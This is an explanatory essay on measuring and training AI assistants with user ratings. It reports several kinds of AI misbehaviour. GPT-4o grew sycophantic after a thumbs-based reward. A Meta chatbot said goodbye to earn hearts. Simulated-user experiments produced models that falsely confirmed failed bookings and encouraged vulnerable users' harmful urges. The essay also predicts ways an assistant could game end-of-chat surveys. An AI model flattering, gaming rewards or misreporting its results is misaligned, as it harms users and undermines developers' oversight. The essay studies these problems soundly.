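A real improvement of 5 points looks like one of 16. A more noticeable thumbs-down button could produce the result in the third row, and combining the website's ratings with the app's could produce the result in the fourth, without the assistant getting any worse.

To compare two versions of an assistant, a team can assign users to them at random and show everyone the same rating buttons, so that changes in design or in the kind of people who use the product don't skew the comparison. The comparison is still imperfect, because a version that makes rarer but more infuriating mistakes might get more thumbs-downs per mistake. The team could also put a clearly visible question below randomly chosen replies. Some users would ignore it, but the team would know how many.

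### How surveys can make an assistant look better

Suppose the same 10,000 replies came from 1,000 conversations of ten turns each, and that 800 of the conversations satisfied the user. Of the satisfied users, 60% (480 people) stay long enough to see a survey at the end, but only 20% of the dissatisfied users (40 people) do. If both groups are equally likely to answer it, 480 / 520 = 92% of the answers are favourable, although only 80% of the conversations satisfied the user.

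Users were satisfied with 90% of replies and 80% of conversations, but a manager with both reports would see 60% approval for replies and 92% for conversations. The manager would naturally conclude that users disliked many of the replies but were happy in the end. The measured 32-point gap is in the wrong direction and comes entirely from who answered.

Dissatisfied users may be more likely to answer once they see the survey, as in customer service, which would lower the figure. If 10% of satisfied users and 20% of dissatisfied users answer, the company gets 48 favourable answers and 8 unfavourable ones, or 86% favourable. The errors cancel out only if dissatisfied users are three times as likely to answer as satisfied ones, and the company could not know that they had.

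The company could show the survey earlier, after a randomly chosen turn, to reach some of the people who leave before the end. But the answers would measure satisfaction only up to that turn. The user in Conversation B, for example, would have given a good rating after the third turn. The company could record the turn number with each answer and compare users at the same turn.

### Likes for single prompts and a later questionnaire

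Few studies of language model tools have asked the same people to rate both individual replies and the whole conversation. *SENSE-7* found that users gave much lower overall ratings to conversations in which they had rated a reply poor for empathy. Bui and colleagues' study is closer to how thumbs ratings work in real products because participants could choose whether to rate.

In one study, 401 people wrote about things they were grateful for or wrote a letter of thanks. For 199 of them, an assistant built on GPT-4o asked questions to help them think, such as how a friendship had influenced a hobby. Each question had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Afterwards, participants filled in the User Experience Questionnaire, which covers how attractive, clear, efficient, dependable, stimulating and novel they found the assistant.

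For the 110 people who had rated at least one question, Bui and colleagues calculated the share of ratings that were likes and compared it with the later answers:

| Later measure | Spearman correlation with share of likes |
|---|---|
| User experience | 0.33 |
| Confidence in own writing | 0.17 |
| Usability | 0.09 |
| Feeling of control over the text | −0.05 |
| Change in life satisfaction | 0.07 |

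Only the correlation with user experience was statistically significant. People who liked more of the questions had a somewhat better opinion of the assistant, but the number of likes wasn't clearly related to how easy they found it to use or whether the exercise improved their well-being. The 95% confidence interval for that correlation (0.33) is roughly 0.15 to 0.5, so the link could be weak or fairly substantial.

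Several things could have lowered the correlation. Participants gave a thumbs-up in about 87% of their ratings on average, which left little variation between them. Someone who rated one question and liked it had the same 100% thumbs-up rate as someone who liked all ten they rated. Participants also used the questionnaire to rate the assistant in general, but used the thumbs to rate whether particular questions were helpful.

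Thumbs ratings also did not capture outages. About 16% of participants in this half of the study mentioned that the assistant was unavailable, showed an error message or never appeared. One wrote that it was "offline" for the whole session. Users who saw no questions had nothing to give a thumbs-down to, but they could still give the assistant a low score in the questionnaire. An outage in a commercial product can likewise annoy thousands of people without producing any bad ratings.

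The other 202 participants used a version that suggested words to continue their text. For this group, Bui and colleagues measured how often people accepted a suggestion instead of using thumbs ratings. Acceptance correlated at 0.22 with user experience and at −0.43 with how far people felt the text was their own. A team that used acceptance as a sign of satisfaction would therefore count as satisfied some people who felt little ownership of their letter. The correlations don't show that accepting suggestions reduced this sense of ownership, since people who felt less attached to the task may have accepted more of them.

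### Thumbs-ups for conversations that people may regret

Users can also approve of a conversation that harms them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", in which the assistant could lead users to believe something false, adopt moral judgments that aren't their own, or act against their values. In one pattern, the assistant wrote romantic messages for users to send word for word and told them how many hours to wait before sending them.

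The researchers used an automatic classifier on more than 500,000 Claude interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. The pattern was the same across topics, so it doesn't only reflect people giving more generous ratings when they talk about relationships than when they ask for code.

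Some transcripts contained signs that the harm had actually happened. Users who had acted on the assistant's advice against their own values gave a well-below-average share of thumbs-ups, and many of their transcripts included regret. In a separate sample of conversations, people who had sent messages written by Claude said things like "I regretted it instantly" and "it wasn't me". The way the transcripts were selected partly explains the low ratings, because regret was one of the signs the classifier looked for. Still, the result fits the idea that ratings given before a user sends a message can differ greatly from ratings given after the user gets a reply.

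Surveying users later would not solve the problem for everyone. Users who had come to believe something false, such as a conspiracy theory that Claude had confirmed, still gave more thumbs-ups than average. Most of those the researchers found acting on such beliefs showed no regret, so they might well report being just as satisfied a month later.

Sharma and colleagues' findings also call for caution because they treated each thumb as a rating of the entire conversation. In a conversation of 100 exchanges, a user might have clicked thumbs-up for a good recipe near the start and asked for a verdict on their partner much later. The researchers also had no data on how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. The 2025 experiment on sycophantic advice partly addresses this, since participants rated the flattering replies higher. In 2025, OpenAI named thumbs feedback as one contributor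 to an overly flattering version of GPT-4o.

The share of thumbs-rated interactions with disempowerment potential rose over time, especially from about June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Or Claude may have made fewer basic mistakes, so that fewer people clicked to complain about them and personal conversations made up a larger share of the ratings. Sharma and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart, and anyone who tracks the content of rated conversations from month to month will have the same difficulty.

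### Long conversations and agent tasks

A single rating gives less information about a long conversation than about a short one. Sharma and colleagues describe some conversations with more than 200 exchanges. If the user clicks a thumb on only one reply in such a conversation, more than 99% of the replies have no rating, and a company that treats the click as a rating of the whole conversation has to apply it to all of them.

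Thumbs ratings are harder to interpret for agents, which are assistants that carry out a task in many steps, such as reading files, changing code and running tests, with little help from the user. Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to add a booking form to a website, and the agent takes 40 steps before reporting that the form works. All 40 steps belong to a single turn, because there was one user message and one final reply. Like a rating of a whole conversation, a thumbs rating on that turn doesn't show which parts were good or bad.

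The developer may not have seen most of the steps. In a Claude Code session, the main agent can start subagents to handle parts of a task, and these have their own transcripts. The developer is mainly rating the final report. If the report sounds confident and the form fails only on phones, the rating will be high until someone opens the site on a phone. The programmers who tested GitHub Copilot on privacy rules often agreed with its wrong answers, so experience does not reliably protect against accepting them.

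Frik and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no rating becomes less adequate as agents grow more independent, because users move from giving instructions to watching. That seems right, although the study tested feedback on chat and shopping features, not agents. More detailed questions would not help much if the user doesn't know what the agent did. For example, a developer could probably say whether a form looks right but not whether the agent deleted a security check in step 23.

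It is also unclear when an agent session ends. Claude Code saves transcripts for 30 days by default so that users can resume a session, and a user who closes the program may only be taking a break. Anthropic avoids the problem by surveying users during the session. *Disable "How is Claude doing this session" feedback prompts in Claude Code*, a developer's blog post, describes the survey as appearing "mid-flow" and explains how to turn it off.

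Asking for a rating mid-conversation reaches some people who will later give up, but it has its own selection problem. The ratings leave out developers who disable the question because it annoys them and those who block the program from sending usage data. If people are more easily annoyed by a survey when the work is going badly, the remaining ratings will be too favourable.

A rating during the session also comes before the developer knows whether the code will keep working. To measure how much this matters, a team could contact a random sample of users a few days later, remind them of the task and ask again. Suppose 85 out of 100 users were satisfied during the session and 70 still are at the follow-up. If the team has linked each person's two answers, it can ask the users who changed their minds what they found.

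## Training an assistant on either rating

Companies also use ratings to train their assistants. This makes any flaw in a rating more serious, because an assistant learns to do whatever raises its score, even if nobody meant to reward it.

### How a rating becomes a reward

Users rate only a small share of replies, so developers often train a *reward model*, a program that predicts how users would rate any reply. The assistant writes several replies to the same message, and training favours those that the reward model scores highest. Developers usually combine this score with others, such as scores for accuracy and safety, and choose how much each one counts.

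What the assistant learns depends on how much of the conversation the reward covers. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a hotel "for the weekend" without saying which weekend. If the assistant asks, the user rates the question 3 because it is a slight nuisance, then rates the correct booking 5. If the assistant guesses, the user rates the quick confirmation 4, then notices that the weekend is wrong and rates the next reply 2.

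| | First reply | Second reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask which weekend | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Guess | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Rewarding each reply only with its own rating teaches the assistant to guess, because guessing gets a 4 and asking gets a 3. The 2 that follows a guess counts against the second reply, although the first one caused the problem. Rewarding the first reply with the total of both ratings teaches the assistant to ask. This remains true if the second rating is multiplied by any γ above 1/3, because the total for asking, 3 + 5γ, is then higher than the total for guessing, 4 + 2γ.

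An assistant rewarded on the total should still guess when it is likely enough to be right. Suppose a correct guess earns 4 and then 5, a wrong guess earns 4 and then 2, and the assistant guesses correctly with probability p. The expected total for guessing is 4 + 5p + 2(1 − p) = 6 + 3p, which is more than the 8 earned by asking when p is above 2/3. If nearly everyone who writes on a Thursday means the coming weekend, the assistant should book that weekend without asking.

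Training on a single rating at the end of the conversation would probably also encourage the assistant to ask questions, but developers would then have to work out how much each reply contributed to that rating.

### The thumbs reward in GPT-4o

After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, in April 2025, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account OpenAI published earlier the same week, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

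The thumbs reward may explain only part of the flattery. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment.

OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good. They included standard sets of questions and an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version while others kept the old one. The company judges its A/B tests by thumbs ratings, which of two replies users prefer, and how much people use the product. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

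The A/B test was a poor check because it relied partly on the same ratings as the training. If training teaches a model to earn more thumbs-ups, a test that counts thumbs-ups will probably show an improvement even if the replies have become only more flattering, not more useful. Asking users to choose between two replies has a similar weakness, since people often prefer the flattering one.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good, take hands-on testing more seriously, and let volunteers try some updates early. OpenAI's first account of the episode included a plan to give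 long-term user satisfaction much more weight, but its longer account gives no method for measuring it.

### Hearts as a reward at Meta

Meta has published more detailed results from training on user reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the heart that people can add to a Meta AI chatbot reply by pressing and holding it. About one reply in 1,000 gets a heart.

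The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They used a million replies, 100,000 of which had hearts, and treated the rest as negative examples. The reward model therefore could not distinguish a satisfied user who didn't react from an annoyed one.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of the assistant. In all three, the rewards for helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3, but the weight for hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million messages from real users.

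| | No heart reward | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 (+9.7%) | 1,280 (+28%) |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is too large to be chance. The 9.7% increase is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 19%. The interval is probably too narrow, because one person may have sent many of the messages. The helpfulness scores came from a second reward model, trained on expert annotators' choices, so they are only indirect evidence of whether users got less help.

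The increase in goodbyes is an example of *reward hacking*, which means earning a reward in a way its designers didn't intend. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often gave hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation. The version with the highest heart weight sometimes tried to end conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times, it kept saying goodbye.

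Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Those questions included general offers such as "How can I help you further?", so the result doesn't show that the assistant asked fewer clarifying questions. But if questions rarely earn hearts, training an assistant on hearts would also discourage it from asking which weekend the user means.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with *retention*, or continued use of the assistant. New users who gave hearts to a share of replies 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. People who like the assistant from the start are probably more likely both to give hearts and to return, so this doesn't show that earning more hearts brings people back.

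The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten versions of the assistant that had not been trained on hearts, the average score it gave each version correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often users gave hearts. But it was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, so a company could not use it alone to decide whether a new version was better.

### Earlier experiments with simulated users

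Before the GPT-4o update, researchers had shown that training on thumbs ratings could produce much worse behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B, on ratings from simulated users.

In one experiment, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The user could not see the failure and tended to rate the assistant badly for mentioning it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had worked, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of the trip. If the assistant in Conversation B had sent a false confirmation instead of an error message, the user might well have rated the last turn 5.

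In another experiment, simulated users told the assistant about harmful urges, such as a temptation to use drugs, and some gave better ratings when it encouraged those urges. Even when only 2% of users did this, the assistant learned to recognize them from what they revealed about themselves and encouraged their urges, while giving the others appropriate advice. An average over all users would hardly change, so a company could easily miss the harm.

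Williams and colleagues tried adding safety examples to the training data and using another language model to remove harmful conversations from it. Both methods helped in some cases, but sometimes the assistant learned subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

The simulated users were designed to reward bad behaviour, and the descriptions of the vulnerable ones hinted that they were gullible. The experiments therefore show what training on ratings can produce under unfavourable conditions, but not how often it happens. The GPT-4o update and Meta's goodbyes are milder examples from real products.

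### Interaction Quality as a reward

Researchers have also rewarded systems for whole conversations. Ultes (2020), in *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs*, did this with Interaction Quality (IQ), the experts' rating that takes the dialogue so far into account. A program estimates the IQ score at the last turn, q, and the reward for a conversation of T turns is

R = 5(q − 1) − T

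A careful rater might give Conversation A an IQ of 3 at the end, so its reward would be 5 × 2 − 6 = 4. If Conversation B ended with an IQ of 1, it would get −6. A smooth booking that also took six turns and ended at 5 would get 14.

The usual alternative is to give 20 points for completing the task and subtract the number of turns. Under that rule, Conversation A and the smooth booking would both get 14, even though Conversation A included a booking for the wrong weekend. The IQ reward is also more practical because the program can estimate IQ without being given the caller's goal.

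Ultes trained the estimator on the 200 rated calls to the Pittsburgh bus line, then used it to train systems that helped simulated users find restaurants, hotels and laptops. With a simulated error rate of 15% in understanding the user, these systems gave the right result in 91% of conversations, compared with 92% for systems trained on task success. Their average estimated IQ was higher (3.20 versus 3.02), and their conversations were slightly shorter (6.5 turns versus 7.1).

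The gain in IQ is small. The same estimator supplied both the training reward and the final score, so a system could have improved its score without making real users happier, as with thumbs ratings in OpenAI's A/B test. Ultes points out that experiments with real users in 2017 had already shown that the general approach worked, though with an older estimator.

### CollabLLM: rewarding a reply for what follows

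A reward for the whole conversation still has to be divided among its turns. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, avoid this by simulating what would happen after each possible reply:

1. The assistant writes a possible reply.
2. A language model playing the user continues the conversation with the assistant, for up to two more turns. This happens three times, since the conversation could develop in different ways.
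3. Each continuation gets a score for how well the assistant did the task, minus a penalty for length, plus a score from another language model for how engaging and interactive the assistant was.
4. The average of these scores is the reward for the reply.

In one example, a user asked for a program that splits a text file into words. One reply supplied the code immediately but also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't asked for. Another reply asked what the user wanted. The first reply scored higher on a reward for immediate helpfulness, but the question scored much higher on the reward that included later turns. The hotel example showed the same reversal, but here the scores came from language models and an automatic test of the code.

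Wu and colleagues then had 201 paid participants write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants. These were the original Llama-3.1-8B, the same model with instructions to ask questions, and CollabLLM, which they had trained from that model with the new reward. Each conversation had at least eight turns. Participants gave a rating from 1 to 10 after every three turns and rated the document and the whole interaction at the end.

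CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. It was also 15.6% faster than the model instructed to ask questions, which often asked unnecessary ones. Ratings of the original model fell from the sixth turn to the ninth, while those of the other two rose over the conversation.

The paper describes the ratings after every three turns as covering the experience so far, but users were asked to rate "the recent 3 exchanges". Each rating therefore covers a short stretch and can't show whether users disliked a particular question when it first appeared. In the hotel example, the assistant lost a point on the first turn for asking a question. The study doesn't show whether real users would take off that point.

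The results support rewarding a reply for its later effects, but they are not evidence for training on end-of-chat surveys, because CollabLLM's reward contained no user ratings. The model may also have learned to ask too many questions. In a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, but it answered 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%. One participant complained that it "asked me to repeat information I had already given it".

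### How an assistant could game an end rating

A rating for the whole conversation would make the wrong-weekend guess less attractive, but an assistant could find other ways to raise it. Some of these have already appeared in tests, while others are only predictions:

| Behaviour | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Saying goodbye early to earn a heart for that reply | Meta's live test |
| Hiding a failure until the user has given a rating | Tests with simulated users |
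| Adding a pleasant close to raise the rating of the whole conversation | Prediction only |
| Asking for the rating at a good moment | Prediction only |

Meta's result makes the third behaviour plausible, but the hearts in that test were reactions to single replies, not ratings of whole conversations. The peak-end rule also gives reason to expect that a pleasant ending would raise the rating of a whole conversation, although a friendly goodbye may not satisfy a user who still has no hotel room.

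Asking for a rating at a good moment could be more effective. Suppose an assistant controls when the survey appears and its reward is the average rating. It could learn to show the survey while a booking still seems to be going well, as after the third turn of Conversation B. Its average rating would rise even though no more users got a room. If it can also end the conversation, it could learn to do so before the user discovers a problem.

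Developers can prevent this by keeping the timing of the survey out of the assistant's control, for example by having a separate program choose the turn at random. Pleasant closings are harder to prevent because they are often appropriate. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the reply also scores well for helpfulness. In their experiment, they combined the two scores, so a gain in hearts could offset a loss in helpfulness.

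### Whether a later rating is a better one

A writing experiment at Microsoft gives some reason to doubt that users judge an assistant more accurately once they have finished using it. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), 297 people each wrote two professional documents with an AI assistant. For the first document, about half of them used a version that made them specify their goal and reader and plan the structure before it wrote a draft, while the others used an ordinary chat assistant. Everyone used the ordinary assistant for the second.

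The planning version led to better writing but a lower rating:

| First document | Ordinary assistant | Planning version |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, from 1 to 4 | 2.90 | 2.99 |
| Helpfulness of the assistant, from 1 to 5 | 4.77 | 4.40 |
| Time spent | 16 minutes | 28 minutes |

A language model scored the writing, and its scores agreed only moderately with human raters' scores. But the human raters, who scored a sample of 107 documents, found a larger advantage for the planning version than the model did, about 0.44 points on the first document. Participants who had used the planning version also did slightly better on the second document, which they wrote without it.

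Participants rated the assistant's helpfulness only once, in a survey straight after the first document. The survey after the second document had no helpfulness rating, and a follow-up three days later covered only the topics and content of what they had written. The study therefore shows that a rating given at the end of a task can favour the assistant that produced the worse result, but it can't show whether people would have changed their minds later.

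Asking participants for the rating three days later might not have made it more accurate. When they gave the rating, they knew how much work the planning had taken, but nobody had told them that it improved their writing. They still would not have known three days later unless someone had shown them the scores. A later rating is more accurate only if the user has learned something relevant since, as when a hotel guest arrives and finds that the booking is for the wrong weekend.

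People also forget what their documents were about. Among those who answered the follow-up, only 46% of the ordinary assistant's users and 65% of the planning version's users could name the topic of their first document, even with lenient marking. Many of those who couldn't would have had little to base a new rating on.

### Measuring results instead of opinions

A company can also wait and measure what happened. It could check whether a hotel guest stayed on the right nights, or whether code still passed its tests a week later. Such measures can reveal problems the user didn't notice, and they are harder to influence with a friendly tone. An assistant that falsely confirmed bookings would earn good ratings at first, but the hotel's records would show that the guests had no rooms.

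One objection is the extra work. The company has to link the result to the conversation, which may require keeping personal data for longer, and someone has to check results that have no automatic record. Waiting for results also slows development. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so it could have waited a month before each one, but it could hardly wait a month for each of the many smaller changes it tests for an update.

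Losing participants over time is a problem whenever the company has to ask users what happened. About half of the participants in the writing experiment didn't complete the three-day follow-up, despite a chance to win one of 20 prizes of more than £30. Nearly the same share dropped out of both groups, so dropout is less likely to have biased the comparison between them. But people who had written better first documents were more likely to return, so the follow-up may not represent everyone who took part. Kewenig and colleagues tested 26 possible predictors of dropping out, so that link could be due to chance.

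It can also be hard to tell what caused a result. Suppose 20% of guests cancel their hotel bookings because their plans change, and a worse version of the assistant raises the cancellation rate to 25%. A team that randomly assigned users to the two versions would need about 1,090 bookings per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the team had to ask users whether they had cancelled, and only half answered, it would need to contact about 2,180 users per version.

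Random assignment would show which version led to more cancellations, but not which reply caused them. Retention has the same problem, and Han and colleagues warn that such long-term signals can be much harder to predict from a reply than hearts are. Delayed results are therefore better suited to deciding whether to release a new version than to rewarding single replies. They are most useful for that decision if the company has not also trained the assistant on them, because such training may teach the assistant to game them too.
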